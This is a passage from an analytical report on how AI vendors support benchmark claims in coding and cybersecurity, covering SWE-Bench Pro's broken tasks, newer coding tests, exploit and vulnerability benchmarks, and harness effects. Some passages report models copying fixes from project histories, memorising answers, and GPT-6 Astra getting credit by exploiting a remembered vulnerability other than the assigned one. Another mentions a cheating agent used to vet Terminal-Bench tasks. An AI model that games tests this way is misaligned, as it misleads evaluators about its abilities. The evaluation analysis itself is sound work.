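
The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, for which its author used Claude. The most common fault was weak testing. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. A task from another program, Flipt, requires a wrong answer because Scale copied the tests before Flipt's developers corrected a mistake that made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". A commenter later reported auditing the entire set, finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after raising this with Scale.

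In February, Scale AI removed several outdated tests from *SWE-Bench Pro*, including some that worked only if the year was 2025, according to the benchmark's update log.

Vendors kept reporting Pro scores, but with warnings. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI put an asterisk on the score when it launched GPT-5.5 in April, with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic said in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Such a footnote is of little use to a buyer unless it gives the number of flagged tasks, or at least shows whether the model still leads when the vendor excludes them.

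On 8 July OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first went through the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed:

- AI agents built on Codex examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a programmer could reasonably have worked out a missing detail. A researcher made the final decision and found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
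- Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw what the filter had found. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

The agents and the engineers agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. Many tasks had narrow or wide tests, as in Verified. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, or instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

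OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and wrote that "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro", but it named no replacement. The true share could well be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter partly used records of how models had failed, so it was probably better at finding tasks that are too hard than tasks that are too easy. That would explain why OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in only 9.4% of the benchmark, while the LessWrong audit of randomly chosen tasks found them to be the most common problem.

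Scale doesn't appear to have answered the July audit in public.

Some observers suspected OpenAI's motives. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction came as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) relayed the charge that OpenAI had rewritten the exam because it couldn't bear to lose to Grok 4.5, a rival model that had just overtaken it. OpenAI did have something to gain, since the top score it cited, 80.3%, matches the one that Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI may have acted out of self-interest, but its findings were almost certainly right. Outsiders had reported the same kinds of flaw months earlier, and Artificial Analysis, which ranks models independently, had dropped the benchmark in June because some models were copying fixes from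 the projects' histories.

### What 80.3% can mean

A model that scores 80.3% on 731 tasks has passed about 587 of them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. Even if the model solved every sound task, at least 75 of its passes must have come from broken ones. The minimum depends on whose count of broken tasks one uses:

| Count | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks |
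|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 |
| OpenAI's 30% estimate | 219 | 512 | 75 |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 |

The real number is probably higher, since no model is likely to have solved every sound task. If a model solved nine in ten of the 512 sound tasks, about 126 of its 587 passes came from broken tasks.

These passes aren't evidence of cheating. "Broken" includes tasks with weak tests, which a model can pass with an honest fix, complete or incomplete. The agents' review put the number of these tasks at 30 (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers put it at 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of them, at least 26 of its passes would be on tasks with some other main flaw by the agents' count, and at least 36 by the engineers' count.

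A model may pass those tasks by following the project's usual style and guessing the name that a strict test requires. It may also remember the real fix from training or find it in the project's history, as *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, documents. The total score doesn't show which of these happened.

The argument works only for scores above about 70%. The best result on Scale Labs' own leaderboard is 61.5%, or about 450 passes, and all of those could in principle have come on sound tasks.

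For a state-of-the-art claim, the size of the lead matters more than the score. Wombatech lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, 11.1 points behind Fable 5. That gap equals about 81 tasks, and OpenAI estimates that about 219 of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Differences in luck, memory or guessing on the broken tasks could therefore account for the whole lead, although Fable 5 also beat Opus 4.8 comfortably on other tests. A vendor could settle the question by rescoring both models on the sound tasks alone, but it would need a list of them.

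### The tests that launches use now

The Astra launch table in September relied on newer benchmarks, and in October one of them got a harder version.

| Benchmark | Owner | Tasks | Grading | Recent leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harbor and the Laude Institute | 66, from volunteers and companies | Automatic checks of the finished work | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
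| DeepSWE v1.1 | Datacurve | 113, written from scratch | Hand-written checks of behaviour | 74.3% (Anthropic's own run, November) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Cognition | Written by project maintainers | Weighted criteria, some blocking | 54.6% (Claude Opus 5.5, October) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Larger changes, from more projects | As in 1.1, with more blocking criteria | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, October) |

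Terminal-Bench covers much more than software repair. An agent may have to produce a mathematical proof, a database, a mechanical design or a musical score. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for version 3.0, which had 74 tasks and a top score of about 34%. Before accepting a task, the Terminal-Bench team gives it to strong agents, and also to an agent whose job is to cheat. Grading takes place in a separate container, an environment isolated from the agent, so the agent can't tamper with the tests.

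For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, leaving 66 according to Snorkel AI, one of the project's sponsors. Two had become too easy, with every current model solving them five times out of five. Models refused to do two more, another two had solutions on the public internet, and the last two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team also repaired 19 tasks and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours, so that strong models rarely run out of time. The rise from 34% on version 3.0 to 58% on version 4.0 is therefore not purely a measure of progress in AI, because the later test had fewer timeouts and a different set of tasks.

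The test has so few tasks that each is worth 1.5 points, so Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in the launch table is between one and two tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both help pay for the leaderboard runs. That is a conflict of interest, but a manageable one, because the team works openly and anyone can download and run the tasks.

The DeepSWE benchmark came out in late May 2026. Its owner, Datacurve, had audited SWE-Bench Pro's graders and found that they accepted faulty work 8% of the time and rejected correct work 25% of the time. Datacurve had a rival product to promote, but OpenAI's audit reached a similar conclusion six weeks later. DeepSWE's tasks are new features, written from scratch, for 91 real projects in five programming languages. The solutions were never submitted to the projects, so a model can't have learned the answers from the projects' code. The reference solutions average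 668 lines. The graders check what the code does and don't require a particular design. According to Epoch AI, every model works in the same harness without internet access and attempts the full set four times.

*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) describes a check that June Kim, an outsider, ran within days of the release. Kim tested each of the 113 reference solutions against its own grader. At first all 113 failed, which Kim traced to a missing component on the test machine. With that fixed, four still failed. The cause could be a bad task, an unreliable test or a change in the software the task depends on. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, and anyone with access to the tasks could have done it. In June, Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which corrected outdated dependencies and dropped unreliable tests.

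DeepSWE's biggest weakness is that it is becoming saturated. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 led at launch with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model. By mid-June, Claude Fable 5 was also at 70%, with GPT-5.5 at 67% on the revised test and overlapping margins of error. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists results of 74.3% from Anthropic's November system card and 74.2% from September. A vendor that claims first place on DeepSWE today probably leads by less than one task. The protection against contamination will also weaken, since the tasks and solutions are online and future models may train on them.

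FrontierCode is instead meant to test whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for version 2.0, each spending over 40 hours per task on projects they maintain. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and there are 43% more blocking criteria. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition changed the reference solution from the code the project had adopted, often because a review had found a flaw. These changes should also make memorisation less useful, because a model that reproduces the project's own fix may fail to meet a criterion.

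The harder version separates models much better. Cognition ran eight models on both versions, and their scores spanned 10.7 points on version 1.1 and 27.8 points on version 2.0. Grok 4.7 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by seven points on the old version and by almost seventeen on the new one. But the criteria include judgements about design, on which good programmers disagree.

A vendor should choose a test that matches the claim it wants to make. Cognition argues that Terminal-Bench tasks spell out the whole job and so isolate raw ability, whereas FrontierCode measures how well a model handles an informal request. If a vendor's model leads only on Terminal-Bench, the vendor has evidence that the model solves hard, well-specified problems, but not yet that a team could give it a vague ticket and merge the result.

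### Internal benchmarks

Vendors also write private tests, whose tasks are unlikely to reach any model's training data through the web. Ganhotra lists several from the spring of 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not say what the tasks were or who had checked them. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor on an "internal autonomous agentic coding evaluation". Cursor built its launch of Composer 2.5 around scores on its own CursorBench.

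Keeping a benchmark private only partly protects it. Developers see the scores while they build the model and can keep whichever changes raise them. After enough rounds, the model fits the test without having trained on it. The vendor also decides which internal results to publish, and can leave a test that shows no improvement out of the launch post.

Errors in the tasks are a bigger worry. Three engineers reviewed each candidate for Verified, and Scale's experts checked Pro by hand, yet both had large numbers of bad tasks. There is no reason to expect fewer in a vendor's private benchmark. If a third of Expert-SWE's tasks were broken, outsiders could not find out, and OpenAI's 4.6-point gain could come from better guesses about what the tests require.

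A private test is still decent evidence for a narrow claim. When a vendor runs its old and new models on the same tasks in the same harness, many of the test's flaws affect both, so a large improvement is probably real. A company that sells a coding tool also knows what its customers ask for, and can test for it better than an academic could. But an internal score can't support a claim to lead the market, especially if the vendor leaves rivals out of the comparison.

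Scale's arrangement is a compromise in which a third party keeps some tasks private and runs everyone's models on them. The vendors can't choose which results to release, but outsiders still can't inspect the tasks. A vendor that wants people to believe its internal scores could publish a random sample of the tasks, let an independent auditor read all of them, and release the full set once it stops using it.

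### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a benchmark score would also publish a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's owners did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark was cleaner than the rest, they would report a separate score for it. The rule would also cover internal benchmarks.

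For Verified, a record of the original review would have done little good, and might have made things worse by reassuring readers, accurately, that three experts had looked at every task. The list of unstated details would have been far more useful. Anyone filling it in for the Pylint task would have had to compare the tests with the description, and would have noticed that the name `get_annotation` appears only in the tests. A simple program could find many such cases. Checks for leaks would have helped only if repeated for each new model, since tasks that one model has never seen may be in the training data of the next.

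Pro is a harder case for the proposal, because Scale had already done much of what Ganhotra asks. It described its human checks, chose licences to discourage training, and wrote down the details that the tests depend on, but nearly a third of the tasks were still broken. The LessWrong audit found that the lists of requirements were themselves a problem, because they often went far beyond what the tests checked. A record of careful procedures would therefore have given readers false reassurance.

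People exposed Pro's flaws by reading individual tasks and publishing what they found. They would probably have caught the problem in February, five months earlier, if an audit trail had included a verdict on each task that others could dispute. OpenAI hasn't met that standard either. Ganhotra notes that it published its findings on both benchmarks without the labels for each task, so nobody else can check its judgements on Pro or rescore a model on the sound tasks.

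Models can score much lower on Scale's private tasks than on its public ones. Wombatech reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on Pro's public tasks and 23.4% on the private ones, while its successor, Opus 4.6, dropped only 4.8 points. GPT-5.4 fell from first place to third. Contamination, harder code, or the smaller number of private tasks could explain some of this. Whatever the cause, a company choosing a model for its own private code would want to see both scores.

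Having five engineers review each of 286 tasks takes 1,430 reviews, more than most benchmark teams can afford. OpenAI's agents found most of the same problems with much less human time, so the cost should fall. The Terminal-Bench team already keeps something close to Ganhotra's trail. Users report faults in public, the team records whether each one is real, and every task has its own change log. Vendors can also use the benchmark's version numbers to decide what to do with old results after an update. If the tasks or the agent's environment changed, they run the models again. If only the grader changed, they regrade the saved work, and if only the documentation changed, the scores stay the same.

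## Choosing evidence for a cybersecurity claim

A claim to be the best model for cybersecurity covers several kinds of work, and a model can be strong in one and weaker in another, as GPT-5.6-Cyber was. Finding a flaw in a large program takes different skills from writing an exploit for it. A third kind is reverse engineering, or figuring out what a program does without its source code. A vendor therefore needs to decide which kind its claim is about before choosing the evidence.

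| Evidence | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle benchmarks | The model has basic hacking skills | Whether it can cope with large, well-protected software |
| Exploit benchmarks | It can turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Whether it could have found the flaw, or remembers it |
| Bug-finding benchmarks | It can locate and trigger a flaw when told roughly where to look | Whether it would find anything without the hint |
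| Reverse engineering tests | It can understand a program without the source code | Whether it can then find or use a flaw |
| Expert assessment | It has done one specific, difficult thing | How often it would succeed |
| Real zero-days | It has found flaws that nobody had reported | Whether other models would have found them too |

### Puzzle benchmarks

Cybench is a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles from past hacking competitions. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge on the first try. Cybench is therefore saturated and can no longer support a claim that a model is state of the art. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of Mythos Preview, reports that the model "mostly saturates" the benchmarks the company had relied on. Before Astra's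 launch, OpenAI retired its internal puzzle set and CVE-Bench, a test based on published vulnerabilities, because they were also saturated.

Puzzles had weaknesses even before models solved them all. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the solutions are often public and that most of the challenges are entry-level. Each puzzle also contains a deliberately planted flaw, and knowing that a flaw exists helps in the search for it. Puzzles are still useful for ruling out advanced capabilities, since a model that fails them is unlikely to break into a modern browser.

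### ExploitBench and Astra's perfect score

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests a harder skill, turning a known flaw into control of the program. The benchmark, built at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 already fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and then tries to progress through 16 steps. On the lowest steps, its input only reaches the faulty code or crashes the engine. On higher steps, it gains some control inside V8's protective barrier, then outside it. On the top step, it can run any code.

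Automatic checks inside the engine decide whether the model has reached each step. They use secret values that change with each run, so a model gets no credit for copying a memory address from a published exploit. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained such a fixed address, and none earned credit. The benchmark doesn't measure whether an exploit would work reliably on other versions of the software, or whether an attacker could use it in practice.

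V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. In the May results, each model had three attempts per flaw, each with up to 300 turns (a turn is a round of thinking followed by one action). Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models reached it on none, although GPT-5.5 reached it on one when it ran in OpenAI's own Codex harness. An average attempt cost $204 with Mythos and $51 with GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley access to Mythos under a collaboration agreement, but they designed the test, so the results are some of the best outside evidence that Mythos was unusually good at writing exploits.

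In September, OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, each score is an average over all 41 flaws. A flaw counts in full if any of five attempts reaches the top of the ladder, and otherwise the model gets partial credit for the steps it reached. Sol may therefore have exploited far fewer than 78.5% of the flaws, and its score isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. Astra's 100% means that it reached the top at least once on every flaw, which it did even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tested.

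But OpenAI wrote in the system card that the scores "may be artificially inflated" because Astra may have seen the vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published vulnerability and got in through that one. ExploitBench apparently gave credit for this, since its checks test what a submission achieves. Lee and Brumley had looked for memorisation in the earlier models and mostly saw them applying general techniques, as a human researcher would, but didn't claim to have ruled memorisation out.

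### The set from June to August 2026

To test Astra on flaws it can't have read about, OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. According to OpenAI, this version contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws from 13 stable Chrome releases. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The test stopped Sol after 300 turns, a limit that a customer wouldn't have, so its score is too low. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

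Memorisation could explain much of the fall from 100% to 39.0%. OpenAI's example shows that Astra remembered at least one old vulnerability well enough to use it. But the new tasks also look harder, because the agent has to succeed against official Chrome releases as well as the V8 engine, while the original uses only a test build of the engine. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so nobody knows what the highest possible score is.

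The scoring seems to have changed too. The new figures are rates of code execution, apparently with no credit for partial progress. If OpenAI had counted how many of the 20 flaws Astra exploited at least once, the score would be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% is probably an average over repeated attempts. That is much stricter than taking the best of five. If Astra had a 39% chance on each attempt at every flaw, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts. Its successes were surely less evenly spread, but the change in scoring could explain a large part of the drop.

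OpenAI could separate these explanations fairly easily by publishing the old results as an average per attempt, which would remove the difference in scoring, and by comparing old and new flaws of the same type on the same kind of target. Until it does, the 61-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much Astra had memorised.

The new set is more useful for comparing the two models. Both scored lower on it, but Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 27.5, even with Sol's more generous score, which is good evidence of a real improvement over Sol. OpenAI didn't run Anthropic's or Google's models on the new set, so the result can't be used to compare Astra with them, and outsiders can't rerun the test. A vendor has to keep building new sets because the vulnerabilities in each one eventually end up in the training data.

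### ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench

OpenAI published scores for three more outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Size of the set OpenAI used | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | 869 tasks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find and trigger a flaw from a hint | 183 flaws | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a private program does | 262 programs | 88.0% | 55.9% |

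ExploitGym covers a wider range of software than ExploitBench: ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To pass, it must run code on the target to retrieve a secret text, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw. There is no partial credit. The judge should catch the kind of substitution that Astra made on ExploitBench, though it can make mistakes. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that, with standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within two hours and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the defences on cut success rates substantially but not to zero, so a vendor that quotes an ExploitGym score should say which setting it used.

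*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Illinois, collects 344 past vulnerabilities in V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine SpiderMonkey, and the Linux kernel. Each task specifies the source files to examine and the type of flaw to look for. The model has 90 minutes to find the flaw and write an input that triggers it. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks. OpenAI used an earlier version without the Linux tasks, which were the easiest for GPT-5.5.

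Much of the paper is about grading, which is difficult. A grader that accepts any crash also credits a model for triggering the wrong bug. On V8, it would have credited Claude Opus 4.6 with 42 successes instead of 23, and GPT-5.5 with 58 instead of 49. A stricter and widely used rule accepts an input only if it crashes the vulnerable version and not the fixed one. That rule rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions, often because the fixed version stopped for a harmless reason. Lee and colleagues therefore use an AI judge that reads the evidence from three versions of the software. When they checked its verdicts, 99.1% of the solutions it accepted were correct, and it had accepted 97.2% of the correct ones.

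OpenAI found that even this grader often failed to show whether a model had triggered the intended flaw. The company added an agent that reviews the model's work and tests whether repairing the intended code stops the crash, and it reported the change to the benchmark's maintainers. The new grader is probably better, but OpenAI's 85.4% therefore isn't comparable with scores from the public grader.

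SRE-Bench deals with memorisation most thoroughly. Spence and colleagues, led from Columbia University with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had experts spend over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch. The programs include games, a file compressor and harmless imitation malware, and average about 17,000 lines of code. The team made 262 versions by compiling the programs in different ways and adding protections against analysis to many of them. To solve a version, a model must complete all six of its tasks. None of the programs is public, so researchers who want a score send their model to the team, which runs the test.

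The team also ran a small experiment to test how much familiarity with the code matters. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 the same compression task on three programs, each compiled in eight ways. The first program was new but small, and the second was a well-known public compressor with about 200 lines changed. Both models solved all eight versions of both programs, for less than $3 a version. The third program was new and large. Sol solved seven of its eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved only three, at more than $24 a version. So neither a public program with a few hundred changed lines nor a set of tiny private programs makes a fair test.

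Astra solved 88.0% of the programs in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure is less useful to a customer because it relies on the benchmark's grader to identify the correct answer among the four, whereas an analyst with real malware would have to work out which answer to believe. Astra got some attempts right and others wrong on 69 of the 262 programs.

OpenAI's launch table puts these results next to 12.5% for Claude Opus 5, which was tested under different conditions. Spence and colleagues ran Opus 5 with its safeguards on, in a standard harness with limited time, whereas the 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol come from runs without safeguards or budget limits. Under Opus 5's conditions, Astra solved 82.3% of the programs that produced a gradable result and Sol solved 31.5%. Astra therefore still has a large lead over Opus 5, but Sol's lead is much smaller than the table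 suggests. Spence and colleagues also report 82.1% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in a single attempt without the limits, which is much closer to Astra.

An average can also hide a weakness that matters to the buyer. Claude Fable 5.1 completed an average of 5.33 of the six tasks on unprotected programs, second only to Astra. When the team added protections to the same kind of build, its average fell to 0.32, while Astra's score hardly changed. Companies that analyse malware mostly deal with protected programs, so they would want the scores on those programs.

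### Expert assessment

No benchmark task is quite like breaking into a current, fully protected product. OpenAI's strongest evidence that Astra could do this came from its own experts, who watched it build working attacks on a browser and an operating system. An assessment like this shows that a model can carry out such an attack, but two successes don't give a success rate, and the vendor chooses the targets. Human help is also hard to exclude entirely. The experts, rather than Astra, noticed that the first browser target lacked some protections.

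A vendor can measure a model's success rate on unpublished flaws by putting them into a fixed test. OpenAI did this with Sandbox Bench, which has 22 challenges in software similar to what it uses internally. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 challenges and Sol on one. That gap is hard to explain by luck or memorization. But OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software until the maintainers have dealt with the flaws, so for now readers have to trust its description of how hard the targets were.

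### Mythos Preview's thousands of vulnerabilities

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its main evidence was that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. Carlini and colleagues give a good reason for using this kind of evidence, that a model can't have memorized a flaw nobody has reported. The search is also useful because developers can fix the flaws it finds.

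The drawback is that nobody can repeat the test. Once developers have fixed a flaw, the next model has to look for other flaws in different code, so two models' totals are hard to compare. A total can also grow because the vendor spent more money. By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and published figures for each stage of checking. A public dashboard gave the numbers of reports and patches, and Coopersmith (2026) quoted it for a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

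| Stage, late May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| High or critical, by Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| High or critical findings that reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities among those | 1,587 |
| Real, and high or critical in the reviewers' view | 1,094 |
| Vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Reported vulnerabilities with a known patch | 97 |
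| Patched vulnerabilities with a public advisory | 88 |

The largest and smallest of these numbers differ by a factor of more than 250, and a headline writer could use any of them. To make sense of such a count, a reader needs to know at least five things:

- How severe the flaws are, in the opinion of someone other than the model. In April, contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues suggested on this basis that there were over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities to come. But of the 1,752 high or critical findings that reviewers had checked by May, only 62.4% kept a rating that high. The early sample was probably not typical.
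- How many are false alarms. Reviewers rejected 9.4% of the 1,752, which is a low rate for this kind of search. They had checked only findings that Mythos considered high or critical, though, so the rate may not hold for the other 16,817.
- What the whole search cost. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.
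- How much people helped. Mythos found almost all the flaws without human intervention after a short opening request. Anthropic's staff had chosen the projects and built the software that divided up the work, and outside contractors checked serious findings before Anthropic reported them.
- What another model or tool would have found. Anthropic reran an earlier experiment on Firefox in which Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181. In another internal test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten programs. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 did not manage this with any.

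Anthropic supplied some information on all five points, which is more than most vendors do. The baseline is the weakest, because the company compared Mythos only with its own earlier models, and mostly on exploits. It did not report how many of the 23,019 findings a cheaper model would have made on the same projects with the same budget.

### What maintainers and other outsiders reported

A maintainer who fixes a flaw confirms it more credibly than a reviewer working for the vendor, because the maintainer has no reason to promote the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare were among the companies with early access to Mythos. Help Net Security reports that each found hundreds of vulnerabilities in its own code with the model's help.

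The best-documented disappointment came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. On 11 May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that Mythos had found one low-severity flaw. Stenberg had signed up for access to the model but never got it, and someone else ran the scan for him. In a passage quoted by bubbles.town, he called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools.

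Stenberg could compare Mythos with other AI tools used on curl before it. According to the repost *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), the earlier tools had led to two to three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. But Mythos came after those tools and could find only what they had missed. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that some experts attribute the result to curl's maturity.

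That explanation is less convincing now than it was in May. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Some date from before the Mythos scan, and others may be in newer code, but the scan probably missed quite a few. Still, one third-party scan is weak evidence about the model. Anthropic ran about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, and a lighter search of curl would have found less however capable the model was.

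The same post describes a later test of Anthropic's tools. In November the company's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real effect on security, three weren't bugs at all, and one was a mistaken report whose suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the scanner uses, so the results can't be attributed to Mythos. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the definition used, since about 91% of the reports pointed to a real problem but only 11% to a vulnerability. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

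Other models were also finding zero-days in difficult targets. While building and running their benchmark, Lee and colleagues found two in V8 with publicly available agents, and one earned a $20,000 reward from Google. Carlini and colleagues mention that Mozilla had received reports of 112 Firefox bugs from Opus 4.6, all of them real. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the quality of security reports to curl rose sharply around March, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

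None of this proves that a smaller model would have found the same flaws as Mythos. A fair test would give the smaller model the whole project and the same budget as Mythos, then count its mistakes as well as its successes. Showing it only the faulty function, after Anthropic has described the flaw, skips most of the work, which is finding that function among thousands of others without raising false alarms about the rest.

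The evidence for Mythos's lead is therefore much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Anthropic's own figures and Lee and Brumley's outside test both show a large gap in writing exploits. Exploit writing was also what worried Anthropic most, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). There is good evidence that Mythos found a great many flaws, but not that only Mythos could have found them.

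### Waiting for patches

When Anthropic made its claim in April, over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. Anthropic said it withheld their details because publishing them would help attackers, so readers could check almost none of them. This is a good reason and standard practice in the industry, but it also means that a vendor can get publicity for a claim months before readers can check it.

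In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and he called Anthropic's "trust us" attitude "a big problem". The low number of patches is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem, because maintainers have limited time. Anthropic says in its update, as quoted by longform.social, that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

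The security company VulnCheck found that five months after the project began, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and developers had fixed 202. In its public record, Anthropic attributes the slow pace to the time human review takes. It also says that the findings come from Mythos Preview "and other Claude models", so by then the total no longer measured Mythos's ability alone.

Anthropic offered a partial solution using cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody can work out the document from the string. In April, Anthropic published the hashes of some of its unreleased vulnerability reports and exploits, and promised to publish each document once the disclosure process was over. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and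 check that it matches the one published earlier.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had that exact document in April. It doesn't prove that the flaw is serious, which outsiders can judge once they have the report, or that Mythos found it without help. Anthropic also chose which documents to hash, and they cover only a small part of the thousands of flaws it claimed.

The promise has a deadline of 90 days plus another 45, counted from when Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. The deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August. Nine-tenths of the findings hadn't reached a maintainer by September, so they had no deadline yet.

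A vendor could improve its evidence with little effort by publishing a hash for every finding, including those that reviewers later reject. This would fix the total from the start and let outsiders calculate the false-alarm rate as the reports came out. In the meantime, the vendor could let the security firms that check its findings publish their own figures for how many they reviewed, how many were real and how severe they were, since these figures would not help an attacker.

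## Running the tests: how the setup changes the score

After choosing a test, a vendor must also choose the harness, instructions, effort level, number of attempts, time and token limits, machine, amount of network access, and safeguards. Several of these settings can change a score by more than the gap between the leading models, so a score describes a model in a particular setup.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

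The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, which tests general reasoning rather than programming, using turn-based puzzle games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's launch table listed GPT-6 Astra at 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published both that score and a score of 62.7% on the same day.

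ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model remembers only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six effort levels:

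| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
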